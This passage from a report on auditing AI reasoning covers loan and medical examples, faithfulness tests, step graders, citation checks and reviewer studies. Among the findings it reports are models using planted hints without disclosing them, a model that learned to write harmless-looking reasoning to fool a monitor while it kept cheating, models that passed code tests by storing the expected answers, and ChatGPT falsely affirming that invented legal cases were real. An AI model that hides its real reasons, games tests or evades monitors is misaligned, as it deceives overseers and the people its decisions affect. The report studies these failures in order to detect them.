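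When Mehta told the models to look for hints and report them, they mentioned the hint every time in one run and 85 to 90% of the time in a later run with more kinds of hint. In a separate comparison, accuracy fell from 43.6% to 27.7% with this instruction, and the share of trials in which models followed the hint rose from 29.5% to 53.2%. The questions were not matched between the groups, so harder questions may explain some of the difference.

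The models also reported hints in 68.2% of 220 trials that contained none. This figure is doubtful because Mehta's software counted any response containing the word "hint" as a report, so even a response saying there were no hints could count.

Mehta also asked the models afterwards whether they had noticed a hint, and 99.4% of replies in the ordinary trials were yes. Mehta takes this as evidence of deliberate omission. But a model can find the hint by rereading the question when asked, so its reply is weak evidence that it noticed the hint the first time.

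### Tampering with the steps

Intervention tests leave the question alone and edit the reasoning. Lanham and colleagues developed several of these in 2023, using Claude models. The auditor saves the model's reasoning, changes it, hands it back and asks for the final answer. There are three usual changes:

- Cut the reasoning short. If the answer is the same after two steps as after ten, the last eight probably contributed little.
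- Corrupt a step, for instance by changing Lind's income from $2,000 to $4,000. If the model still refuses her, it may not have relied on that step.
- Paraphrase the steps. If the answer changes although the meaning does not, the exact wording may have carried information that a reader can't see.

Lanham and colleagues found that a model's written steps influenced its answer much more on some tasks than on others. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a model still answered that the square root of 144 is 12 after the step "144 = 12 × 12" was deleted.

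The results of editing a step are hard to interpret, though. If the answer doesn't change, the model may have ignored the step, used it but had another way to reach the same result, or corrected the planted error without writing the correction down. If the answer changes, the model may be reacting to edited text that is unlike anything it would write. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* describes an alternative that leaves the text unedited. Researchers make the model unlearn the knowledge behind a step and check whether its answer changes.

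### Changing the decisive factor

In a counterfactual test, the auditor changes the facts of the case. If Lind's $2,000 income is given as the deciding factor in the model's reasoning, the auditor enters $3,000 and runs the application again. An approval supports the stated reason, but a second refusal does not refute it, because her debts alone might have been enough for a refusal. The auditor should therefore change the income and the debts separately, then both together. Changing her time at her address, which does not appear in the reasoning, would show whether the model had also relied on that.

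Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, treat faithful reasoning as a kind of consistency, in which a model's description of its own behaviour should match what it does on related inputs. Checking for this consistency is probably the most practical of the tests for a bank, because it needs no access to the model's internals and uses realistic applications instead of planted answers. But it can only uncover a hidden factor if somebody thinks to vary that factor.

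### Detectors fail on wrong answers

All these tests take extra runs for each case, so a bank with thousands of applications would want software that flags suspicious reasoning automatically. Angdembay and colleagues compared such detectors with human labels on 1,303 pieces of reasoning from four models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The annotators marked 340 pieces as unfaithful, and 233 of those led to wrong answers.

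The study scores a detector by how often it rates a random unfaithful piece of reasoning as more suspicious than a random faithful one, so guessing would score 0.5. When the answer was correct, three formula-based detectors scored between 0.63 and 0.67. When it was wrong, none did detectably better than chance. GPT-4o-mini did better when asked to judge the reasoning, but its score also dropped, from 0.830 on correct answers to 0.679 on wrong ones. Detection was therefore weaker on wrong answers, where an auditor most needs to know what went wrong.

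One standard formula for faithfulness deletes each reasoning step in turn and averages the change in the probability of the original answer. If deleting three steps changes the probability by 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, the score is 0.2. A higher score should mean more faithful reasoning, but the human labels tended to show the opposite, and the formula was useful only when the researchers treated lower scores as more faithful. They suggest that a model that can solve a problem will work out the answer again without the missing step, whereas an argument built to fit a fixed answer no longer supports it once a step is removed.

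*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) compared two models. When a hint changed its answer, one model disclosed the hint 89.4% of the time and the other 54.3%. Blocking access to the written reasoning shifted answers less in the model that disclosed hints more often.

The labels come from a single collection. The annotators could probably see which answers were wrong, and this may have made them more suspicious of the reasoning. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026), which uses its own mathematical measure of unfaithfulness, found no consistent link with wrong answers, though answers that drew on the wrong steps tended to be more uncertain. So it is unclear whether unfaithful reasoning clusters around wrong answers, but the detectors fail on wrong answers either way.

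Looking inside the model may help. A simple classifier trained on the internal states of Llama-3.1-8B scored about 0.67 on wrong answers, but the same method gave no reliable results on Qwen-2.5-7B. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) proposes a more elaborate detector that tracks how these states change across layers and as the reasoning proceeds. Both approaches require access to the model's internal states, which a bank that rents a model from its developer is unlikely to have.

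Training data is another difficulty. Angdembay and colleagues also told models to justify an answer they had been given. These fake justifications were easy to spot, but detectors trained on them did not work on reasoning that people had labelled unfaithful. Detectors trained on examples where a model followed a hint without mentioning it did work on that reasoning in some cases.

### Steps that look important

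Even when the reasoning as a whole influences the answer, a reader may not be able to tell which parts did. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested this on mathematics problems with small Qwen3 models. They stopped the reasoning at each step, let the model finish from there 50 times, and recorded how often it reached its original answer. They counted a step as important if including it clearly changed that share, by more than 10 percentage points.

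In one solution, the model checked for a mistake twice, in similar words. The first check made no difference, but the second found a sign error in a point's position and raised the chance of reaching the final answer from about 52% to about 94%. Steps like that were rare. In the smallest model, without its long-reasoning mode, only about 2% of steps mattered.

The researchers then asked other language models to pick out the important steps from the text. Noise in the data limits how well any judge could do, but the best of these models fell far below that limit. Models trained for the task did better. Of the 0.5% of steps they ranked highest, 55 to 60% were actually important in solutions with wrong answers, but only 8 to 16% in solutions with right answers. Important steps may be easier to find in wrong solutions because these often go wrong where they state the final answer, which is an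 obvious place to look.

An answer can depend on a step that makes no difference by this measure. If a model would almost always write a certain calculation next, writing it barely changes the odds of the answer. But a loan officer who reads ten fluent steps still cannot tell which one determined the decision, and would have to check separately whether each step is valid.

### Does the reasoning explain the answer?

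Barez and colleagues argue that written reasoning is not an explanation unless something else verifies it. The answer must depend on the written steps, and the steps must leave out no critical cause. They doubt that current models can reliably meet this standard, because a model computes along many paths at once and the text describes only one. For example, researchers traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal activity as it added 36 and 59, and found that it combined ordinary addition with something like a lookup table of approximate sums. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the carrying method taught in schools.

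Many papers on chain of thought mistakenly assume that the reasoning is faithful. In a sample of 1,000, 21.7% built methods or safety arguments on that assumption, including 14 of the 35 on medical AI. The exact share depends on how the papers are classified, and an earlier version of the study, *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), put it at about 25%.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) reply in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that hint tests count incomplete reasoning as unfaithful. Any text has to compress what the model did, so a missing hint doesn't prove that the rest is false. For some models, more than half of the reasoning that failed the hint test was faithful by other measures. With more computation, the rate at which hints were mentioned rose to as much as 90% in some settings. They also found that a hint can change the answer through the written steps even when those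 steps never mention it.

This is a fair objection to treating hint tests as a complete measure of faithfulness. But the objection would be little help to Lind if the model refused her because of her address and its written reasoning mentioned only her income.

A stronger defence is that some tasks are too hard for a model to do without writing out its reasoning. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), by the evaluation group METR, suggests treating the text as a scratchpad and asking whether it contains enough information to monitor the model in practice. Emmons and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform well. Models often use simple hints without mentioning them, but they mostly stop doing so when a hint is too complicated to use without written working. Du and colleagues likewise found that solutions to harder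 problems were more likely to contain at least one step that mattered.

Anthropic's finding that faithfulness was lower on harder questions seems to contradict this, but a planted answer makes a hard question easy, because the model can copy it. Du and colleagues saw a similar effect when they asked a small model to judge 100 moral disputes. Without a hint, 58% of its responses contained a step that mattered. With a hint, only 15% did, and the model agreed with the hint 95% of the time.

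A model can also need the extra text but not its content. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which meaningless filler, such as rows of dots, helped specially trained models solve problems they had previously failed.

The defence therefore fits some recommendations better than others. A model may be unable to do a long calculation or make a plan with many stages without written working, and in those cases the reasoning is good evidence, though not proof, of how it reached its answer. Comparing an applicant's income with a minimum takes almost no working, so a model could refuse Lind for an unstated reason and write the comparison afterwards.

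### Training for faithfulness

Developers have tried to train models to disclose more. Training DeepSeek's model to reason at length seems to have helped. Barez and colleagues cite a test in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, against 7% for DeepSeek-V3. Anthropic rewarded Claude for correct answers on more complex tasks, hoping it would rely on its reasoning and so disclose more. Disclosure rose modestly, then levelled off.

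Rewarding reasoning that looks good can backfire. When Baker and colleagues based a model's reward partly on a monitor's verdict on its reasoning, the model learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while continuing to cheat. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) instead rewards reasoning that helps a second model predict what the first will do when the input changes. This is close to using the counterfactual test as a training goal.

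Jia and colleagues left the reward alone and changed how the model learns from it. In their most consistent method, only the reasoning part of the text directly drives the adjustments to the model, which discourages shortcuts from the question straight to the answer. They tried it on three tasks:

- In arithmetic with a hint that was right 75% of the time, ordinary training taught a model to copy the hint and rarely mention it. The new method made it mention the hint more and resist wrong hints better.
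- In a task of repairing faulty code, models learned to pass the visible tests by storing the expected answers in a table. Ordinary training left this trick almost entirely out of the reasoning. The new method made it much more visible but did not stop it.
- In general mathematics, the researchers trained without hints and added wrong ones afterwards. The new method followed them about as often as ordinary training did, but when it did, the reasoning reflected the hint about 90% of the time on a loose count.

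These models were small, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the systems that banks and hospitals use. Better disclosure would help an auditor find bad reasons even where it doesn't prevent them. But *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* warns that training a model to do well on one measure of faithfulness may not improve it on others. If a supplier claims to have trained its model to reason faithfully, the auditor should check that claim with a test that the supplier did not train on.

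## How are invalid steps and unsupported claims found?

An auditor can also check whether the written reasons support the conclusion, without asking whether they faithfully describe what the system did. If Marta Lind's debts take 35% of her income and the limit is 40%, the step to the conclusion that her debts are "too high" is invalid. The auditor needs the text, the case file and any sources the text cites, but not access to the model.

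### Checking a recommendation claim by claim

Suppose a clinic's language model writes this about a hypothetical patient, Daniel Okoro:

> Mr Okoro has had a sore throat for three days and has a temperature of 38.5°C. Strep throat, a bacterial infection, causes both. He therefore has strep throat. Penicillin clears the symptoms five days sooner (Hale 2014). Prescribe penicillin.

The patient and the Hale trial are both fictional. The auditor splits the text into claims that could each be true or false on their own, and marks each one as a premise (a starting fact), an inference (something drawn from earlier claims) or the conclusion.

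| | Claim | Type | What the auditor finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | He has had a sore throat for three days | Premise | True, according to his record |
| 2 | His temperature is 38.5°C | Premise | True, according to his record |
| 3 | Strep throat causes both symptoms | Premise | True, according to any textbook |
| 4 | He has strep throat | Inference from 1, 2 and 3 | Does not follow |
| 5 | Penicillin clears the symptoms five days sooner | Premise with a citation | The trial exists but did not measure this |
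| 6 | He should take penicillin | Conclusion from 4 and 5 | Unsupported |

To test an inference, the auditor assumes that the claims behind it are true and looks for a way the conclusion could still be false. Claim 4 fails this test because viruses also cause sore throats and fevers. The step is valid only if nothing except strep causes these symptoms, and writing down this unstated premise makes the mistake obvious.

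Few medical inferences are certain, so the auditor usually has to judge how likely a claim is, given the premises. If 15 in every 100 adults who come to the clinic with these symptoms have strep, claim 4 has a 15% chance of being true. Suppose a throat swab is positive for 90% of people with strep and 5% of people without it. Out of 100 adults with these symptoms, about 14 with strep and 4 without it would test positive, so a positive swab would raise the chance to roughly 75%.

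Claim 5 is unsupported despite its citation, because the cited trial counted complications, such as abscesses, and did not record how long symptoms lasted. Claim 6 loses its support because it depends on claims 4 and 5, but it contains no new mistake, so counting it as a third error would count the same faults twice.

Audit software needs names for the errors it looks for. Besides the circular reasoning, contradiction and overgeneralisation mentioned earlier, Yuan and colleagues use three labels: missing assumption, unjustified inference and invalid precondition (a step that relies on something nobody has established). Claim 4 could arguably go under any of the three, so comparisons of how often each type occurs may be unreliable.

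### What the text leaves out

Okoro's record also shows a severe allergic reaction to penicillin. Following the advice could kill him even if every sentence about his illness is true. Checking each sentence would not reveal this danger, so the auditor needs a separate list of what sound reasoning about such a case should cover.

*VeriDx* (Cao and Chen, 2026) derives lists of this kind from clinical guidelines on respiratory disease. For each diagnosis it considers, a model must meet requirements such as checking the key evidence, ruling out alternatives and considering useful tests. The reasoning about Okoro fails at least two of these, since it neither rules out a virus nor mentions a swab. *MedPRMBench* (2026), a test set for medical reasoning, has 14 types of error, including missed safety checks and skipped prerequisites, which tests built on mathematics do not cover.

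Reasoning can also omit something smaller than a test, such as a qualification. In *Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026), annotators were asked to label each segment of a model's clinical reasoning as correct, incorrect or uncertain. A segment counted as uncertain if it sounded plausible but left out an important qualification. For example, "Penicillin treats strep throat" would count as uncertain if the reasoning didn't mention the patient's allergy.

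Software is poor at detecting omissions when given only the finished text. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) cites work by Fox and colleagues in which language models judging clinical notes detected added or altered content but did little better than chance on omissions. Ghafouri's own experiment started with 193 correct runs by AI agents that look up test results and place orders in a simulated patient-record system. Ghafouri made 416 copies of these runs and planted an error in each, such as a dose ten times too high or a skipped blood test. Six language models then judged the originals and the copies separately.

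The experiment scores a judge by the share of faulty runs it flags minus the share of matching correct runs it flags, so a judge that flags everything scores zero. The table shows the results for judges told to examine each step, on errors that left the agent's final answer unchanged.

| What the judges saw | Score | Correct runs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The task and the final answer | -0.01 | 54% |
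| Also the agent's commands | 0.46 | 39% |
| Also the record system's replies | 0.81 | 7% |

The result in the first row was almost inevitable because the faulty and correct answers were identical. The benchmark's original grader had the same weakness and passed all 38 runs in which the agent had skipped a required test. Showing the judges the agent's reasoning as well did not help overall, and it lowered their score on misreported values by 0.18. Perhaps a fluent explanation makes a wrong number look right. An auditor should therefore read the patient's file before the model's explanation of it.

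### Models that grade each step

Checking claims by hand is slow, so researchers train models to do it. A step grader (a "process reward model" in the technical literature) assigns each step in a piece of reasoning a probability of being correct. The auditor picks a threshold and reviews the steps that fall below it. If a grader gave claim 4 about Okoro a probability of 0.2 and every other claim more than 0.8, a threshold of 0.5 would flag only claim 4.

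Graders are trained on labelled reasoning steps. Lightman and colleagues published 800,000 human labels on steps in mathematical solutions in 2023, but labels from doctors or lawyers cost far more. *EviGen* (2026) avoids this cost by using one language model to insert five types of error into individual steps of clinical reasoning, then training a smaller model to recognise them. The smaller model flags suspicious steps for the clinician, along with the likely type of error. Planted errors may differ from natural ones, however, and detectors of unfaithful reasoning had this problem when researchers trained them on fake justifications.

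Yuan and colleagues' system also repairs the errors it finds. It records each error's location and type, and a condition that the corrected step has to meet. It then edits only the faulty steps, checks the result, and repeats this up to ten times. In one case, a model had guessed that an arena's capacity was 3,700 because similar arenas hold 3,500 to 4,000. The system marked this as an unjustified inference and made the model find a sentence that gave the actual number.

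On a set of questions that require combining several sources, the share of reasoning with no detected errors rose from 25% with ordinary step-by-step prompting to 81% with the full system. But the same auditing method did the repairs and the scoring, so some of the improvement may come from the model learning to satisfy the auditor. The repairs did not make the answers more accurate, which supports this suspicion. Without the repair stage, only 34% of the reasoning had no detected errors, but 44.0% of answers were exactly right, compared with 43.7% with repairs. The models were also small, with at most 8 billion parameters.

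### Finding the first wrong step

Most tests of step graders measure whether the grader finds the first wrong step. Once a step is wrong, people disagree about whether later steps that build on it are also wrong, as with claim 6 about Okoro. The first mistake is also the most useful one to find, because everything that depends on it must be rechecked.

For *LSR-Ben*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,595 solutions to problems in four sciences and five kinds of logical reasoning. Three annotators looked for the first wrong step in each solution. The researchers discarded about 15% of solutions because no two annotators agreed or because the annotators found no error in a solution with a wrong final answer. A model's score is the harmonic mean of how often it finds the first wrong step in a flawed solution and how often it accepts a sound one. The harmonic mean penalises imbalance,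 so a model that accepts 90% of sound solutions but finds only 40% of first errors scores 55, compared with an ordinary average of 65.

| Model | Mathematics | Average of nine science and logic areas |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-flash | 84.4 | 64.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.1 | 58.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 81.0 | 56.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a step grader | 78.3 | 37.4 |
| VersaPRM, a step grader trained on more than mathematics | 51.5 | 34.1 |

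The first three are general language models that reasoned at length before answering. The best specialist grader nearly matched them in mathematics but was far behind them in other subjects. Even the leader, Gemini-3.8-flash, scored only 56.5 in chemistry and 50.1 in deductive logic. Stronger models have come out since, but the gap between mathematics and other subjects matters for audits because a vendor may well quote the mathematics score.

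The two kinds of model also make different mistakes. In flawed solutions, the four best step graders missed the first error 53% of the time on average and flagged an earlier, sound step 23% of the time. The four best general models missed the first error 27% of the time on average and flagged a sound step too early 29% of the time. GPT-5.5, without extended reasoning, missed 18% of first errors but flagged a sound step too early in 42% of flawed solutions. The step graders did worst on errors of knowledge, missing 67% of them. An auditor who wants to avoid missing errors should therefore probably start with a general model and expect to spend time dismissing false alarms.

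Finding the first error is harder than judging steps in general. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), which covers AI agents that use software tools, the strongest model labelled 81.6% of steps correctly but found the first error 65.8% of the time.

One reason is that a mistake may look harmless until something later exposes it. If a doctor's reasoning picks the wrong diagnosis early on, the following steps may all be sensible for that diagnosis, and the trouble shows only when a test result does not fit. A checker that reads forwards will blame the test result. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, tackle this as follows:

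1. Check whether each step follows from the ones before it, and whether it gives a valid basis for the one after it.
2. Where a step passes the first check but fails the second, split that part of the reasoning into smaller steps and check again.
3. Draw up a shortlist of up to five places where the error could have started.
4. Rewrite each of these steps in turn, see whether the inconsistency disappears, and use the results to choose the likeliest origin.

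Depending on which of four language models did the checking, the method found the first wrong step in 68 to 81% of flawed solutions to school mathematics problems, but in only 27 to 42% of flawed medical reasoning. It usually beat simpler methods on the medical cases but raised more false alarms than some of them. With DeepSeek-V3.2, it rejected about half of the sound medical reasoning. Its score also fell with length, from 98% on the smallest problems in an artificial arithmetic task to 57% on the largest.

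A clinic could use flags from software with these results to decide which recommendations a person reads first, but it could not rely on the software to clear a recommendation, so that person could not treat the absence of a flag as approval.

### Contradictions and reasoning that doesn't lead to the answer

Some checks target narrower faults and need no special training. In a contradiction test, a language classifier labels whether one sentence supports a second, contradicts it or does neither. In *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs*, Şenol, Agrawal and Liu (2026) apply this test to each pair of neighbouring steps. Across seven models and four sets of questions, they found no significant correlation between this measure of coherence and the share of correct answers.

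No two neighbouring sentences about Okoro contradict each other, so the recommendation would get a perfect score despite its bad inference. The test would also miss a contradiction between the first paragraph and the last, because it compares only neighbouring sentences. It takes little compute and its flags may be worth checking, but a high score is almost no evidence that the argument is sound.

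A consistency scan asks whether the reasoning leads to the stated answer. Santano (2026), in *Reasoning Consistency Scanning*, has a language model sort each transcript into one of six types of failure, or none:

- **Absent reasoning:** the text never engages with the question.
- **Contradictory reasoning:** the reasoning argues for incompatible things.
- **Apparent confusion:** it wanders without reaching a conclusion.
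- **Reasoning reversal:** it concludes one thing and the answer is another.
- **Reasoning abandonment:** it raises a consideration that the answer ignores.
- **Perfunctory reasoning:** it is too thin to have produced such a specific answer.

Santano tested the scanner on 60 transcripts. Most of the faulty ones were made by editing real transcripts to introduce a failure. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, 96% of the scanner's flags were correct and it caught 71% of the failures. With the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, those figures fell to 73% and 63%. Even with Opus, the scanner correctly classified none of the five cases of contradictory reasoning, perhaps because the planted contradictions were subtle.

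The scanner flagged between 0 and 26% of real transcripts from safety tests of three models, depending on the model and the test. In one case, Gemini 3.1 Pro had to guess which stage of its development a text came from. Its reasoning ended by favouring an evaluation, but it answered initial training. Such reversals were fairly rare. Most flags were for thin or missing reasoning, and the developer's software gives outsiders only a summary of Gemini's reasoning. Gemini's 26% rate may therefore reflect the summaries more than the model.

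A consistency scan is useful to an auditor because it works on old records, whereas tests of faithfulness require running the model again. The scan would catch a letter that lists reasons for approving a loan and then refuses it, but it would miss the errors in the paragraph about Lind, because the false income figure and unsupported claims all lead to the refusal.

### Spotting an error and naming it

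A checker can reject a bad argument for the wrong reason. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested detecting flaws and identifying them separately, by asking models whether a long answer was flawed and, if so, what the flaw was. Their five datasets cover medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language with strict grammatical rules. Experts wrote or checked the description of each error.

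For the medical dataset, the researchers chose 319 exam questions, 80% of which a version of GPT-4 had answered wrongly. Two clinicians reviewed each of its written answers, spending a median of 29 minutes per question. The researchers excluded 97 questions because neither clinician agreed with the official answer, leaving 222.

| Checker | Correctly judged the answer sound or flawed | Named the expert's error in flawed answers |
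|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 84% | 66% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 62% | 30% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45% | 5% |
| One clinician | 58% | 34% |

These models date from early 2025 and are far weaker than current ones, so their scores are out of date. The gap between the columns remains useful because it shows that a score for spotting bad answers can greatly overstate how well a checker tells a doctor what to fix. Another language model judged whether each description matched the expert's, which adds some uncertainty to the second column.

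A right answer makes bad reasoning harder to spot. In the programming dataset, models read arguments about whether a piece of code worked. o3-mini identified the flaw in 60% of the arguments that reached the wrong verdict, but in only 24% of the faulty arguments that reached the right one. Human programmers identified it in 26% of the second group. Those scores are low partly because experts often disagreed about what was wrong. Still, auditors will miss many reasoning errors if they examine only wrong recommendations, and they should expect to catch a smaller share of the errors when the recommendation is right.

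Expert disagreement also limits how precise any claim-by-claim check can be. In one study, at least two specialists reviewed every sentence of 452 model-written arguments in law, surgery and Lojban. In both law and surgery, about a fifth of the sentences drew an objection from exactly one reviewer. When reviewers disagree about whether a sentence is misleading, an auditor should record the disagreement and not force a verdict.

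### Checking the sources

A citation needs three checks: whether the source exists, whether its findings support the claim, and whether they apply to the case. The trial cited for Okoro exists, but it doesn't support the claim because it never measured how long symptoms lasted. If it had measured this and found a five-day difference, but only in children under ten, it would support the general claim and still be weak evidence about a grown man like Okoro.

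Invented sources are the easiest errors to catch if someone looks them up. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up, and the judge imposed a $5,000 fine. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it answered that they were. Asking the same model again is a very weak check, but a search of a legal database would have exposed the problem in minutes.

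Many lawyers have repeated the mistake. By November 2025, a public database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin listed more than 500 court cases worldwide involving material invented by AI, mostly citations, and the total has grown since. The database includes only cases in which a court noticed or addressed the problem, so it can't show what share of filings contain invented citations.

Real sources that don't support the claim are probably a bigger problem for advice systems than invented sources, because many of these systems now search the web or a document library and so mostly cite things that exist. *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes SourceCheckup, a program built to measure this problem. It splits a model's answer into separate statements, fetches the cited sources and uses a language model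 to judge whether they support each statement. The researchers ran it on seven models, using 800 medical questions and about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources, and had doctors check a sample of its judgements.

Between 50% and 90% of the answers, depending on the model, were not fully supported by the sources they cited. GPT-4o with web search was one of the better systems, yet about 30% of its individual statements were unsupported, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one such statement. An unsupported statement may still be true, as when a model states a well-known medical fact but cites a page that does not mention it. But a patient who clicks the link cannot tell whether the statement is wrong or only badly cited, and the citation makes it look better checked than it is.

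The third check matters most in law, where a source can be real, accurately quoted and no longer valid. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested commercial legal research tools, including some whose makers had advertised them as avoiding invented citations. They wrote more than 200 legal questions, fixed the study design in advance and graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or if it wrongly claimed that a source supported it.

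The tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions. They did better than GPT-4 without a legal database, so looking up documents helped but didn't eliminate hallucinations. In one answer about abortion law, the LexisNexis tool relied on the standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. That answer would pass a check that the case exists and contains the standard, so catching the error requires checking whether the case is still good law.

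Both studies tested products that have changed a great deal since, so their percentages are not a reliable guide to today's error rates. Their method remains more useful than those figures, and it also shows that the number of working links in an answer is a poor measure of how well the answer is supported.

### When a program can verify every step

In mathematics, a program can check an entire argument. A mathematician or a model writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, where every expression has one exact meaning. A small program then checks the proof and accepts it only if every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms, earlier steps or theorems already proved. It would reject a proof that went from *a* − *b* = 3 to *a* = 3 − *b*, for example, because the sign of *b* is wrong (5 − 2 is 3, but 3 − 2 is not 5).

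In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model, then withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*, 2026). About 45% of the papers, or roughly 325, came with proof code that a computer could check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Human referees could not get through that many papers quickly. For the rest, a reader still has to follow the argument line by line.

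Even when a program has checked a proof, someone has to read the formal theorem and confirm that it means the same thing as the claim in the paper. The check guarantees that the theorem is true as written in Lean, but not that it is as strong as a reader of the English version would expect.

Parts of ordinary advice can be checked in a similar way. A short program could apply the bank's income and debt limits to Lind's application, and it would reject the claim that her debts are too high. But it would accept the claim that her income is below the minimum, because applying the limits can't show that the income figure is wrong.

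Medical, legal and credit advice is hard to formalise in full, mainly because the most important premises are facts about a person that somebody has to get from payslips, examinations or witnesses. Many of the rules also use words such as "reasonable" or "severe", which a programmer could define only by making a judgement that a court or a doctor might not share.

The inferences also differ, because one more fact can make good advice wrong, while adding a true premise to a valid proof never makes it invalid. If a swab had confirmed that Okoro had strep, penicillin would have been a sensible recommendation until someone read the line about his allergy. A program could check for allergies, because designers know to include that rule, but nobody can list in advance every fact that might matter.

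Fixed rules can still handle the checks they suit. Ghafouri combined the language-model judges with a rule-based checker that could read the full patient record, and together they caught 97% of the planted errors. The rules covered checks such as matching the patient's identity, calculating the dose and confirming that a required test came before an order. The result probably overstates how well the rules work, because Ghafouri had planted types of error that the rules were well placed to catch, and had used a similar checker to select the correct runs. But wrong doses are common and dangerous, and a clinic can find them without a language model.

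## Do explanations help reviewers notice wrong advice?

An auditor may spend half an hour on one recommendation, but in daily use the last person who could catch an error is a reviewer with other cases waiting, such as the officer handling Marta Lind's loan or the doctor reading the advice about Daniel Okoro. Many organisations show reviewers an explanation partly because they hope that a reviewer who sees bad reasons will reject the advice.

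Researchers test this by giving people cases with advice, some of it wrong, and varying what comes with the advice. They need to score responses to right and wrong advice separately, because overall accuracy can hide over-reliance and even make a worse explanation look better. For example, in a yes-or-no task where 90% of the advice is right, reviewers who see only the bare answer might accept 80% of the right advice and 40% of the wrong advice, so 78% of their decisions are correct. Explanation A changes those acceptance rates to 85% and 30%, so it helps reviewers tell right advice from wrong. Explanation B changes them to 90% and 50%, so it only makes reviewers more likely to accept any advice. Yet reviewers make more correct decisions with B than with A, 86% against 83.5%, because most of the advice is right.

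Few studies of explanation methods involve reviewers. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* cites a review that found 37 studies applying explainable AI to skin-cancer images. Only three of them measured the effect on people's performance or confidence.

In early experiments, explanations did not clearly help people notice wrong advice. Bansal and colleagues (2021) had people judge product reviews and answer logic questions from a law school admission test, with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked hospital clinicians why patients were struggling to breathe. Unaided, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Their accuracy fell by 11.3 points when they received advice from a deliberately biased model, which for example diagnosed pneumonia whenever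 the patient was 80 or older. *Local Deployment of Open-Weight Language Models in Dermatology* cites this drop as a sign of uncritical acceptance. Heat maps showing that the model relied on irrelevant parts of the X-ray made no clear difference.

Explanations in those years were mostly highlighted words and heat maps. A language model can now write a fluent argument for any recommendation, and newer experiments have tested whether such arguments are better at helping reviewers notice wrong advice.

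### Four projects with written explanations

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, ran two experiments with photographs of skin. In one, 623 people without medical training decided whether each of 12 marks was a harmless mole or melanoma, a dangerous cancer. The AI was right on ten of the 12. In the other, 153 primary care physicians had the much harder task of naming the disease in 12 photographs, and the AI was right about 79% of the time. Each participant saw the AI's prediction and confidence level, either alone or with a heat map, a set of similar images or a written explanation. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026. *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (Digital Health Insights, 2026) cites figures from that version, and the main ones match those in the 2025 version.

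In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 US radiologists 20 real cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with almost no explanation, in a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each, or at the end of step-by-step reasoning.

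In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues studied this question outside medicine. They worked with MIT Solve, an organisation that funds social enterprises, and had 228 people screen 48 real entries to a health competition, deciding whether each should go on to the next round. The screeners worked without AI, with GPT-4's pass-or-fail recommendation, or with the recommendation and its reasons.

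In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues asked 320 people online to predict from a table of facts whether a student had passed a course, or whether someone earned more than a set amount. Some saw only GPT-4o's prediction, while others also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

| Experiment | Right advice, with and without written reasons | Wrong advice, with and without written reasons |
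|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, lay people | Accuracy rose 13.4 points with reasons, 8.6 without | Accuracy fell 21.1 points with reasons, 14.6 without |
| Xu and colleagues, physicians | Over all cases, accuracy rose 17.7 points with reasons, 25.8 without; the gap could be chance | Accuracy barely changed in either format |
| Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists | Followed 91 to 94% with step-by-step reasoning, 81 to 90% with the near-bare answer | Followed 30% with step-by-step reasoning, 25 to 31% with the near-bare answer |
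| Lane and colleagues, screeners | Decisions no better with reasons than without | Followed mistaken rejections more often with reasons |
| Marusich and colleagues, online participants | Followed more often with reasons | Followed more often with reasons |

None of these results shows written reasons making reviewers clearly better at rejecting wrong advice. In three of the five rows, reasons made them worse at it.

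### More agreement with good and bad advice

The lay experiment is the clearest case, because it compares four formats on the same task.

| What came with the AI's advice | Change in accuracy, right advice | Change in accuracy, wrong advice | Change overall |
|---|---|---|---|
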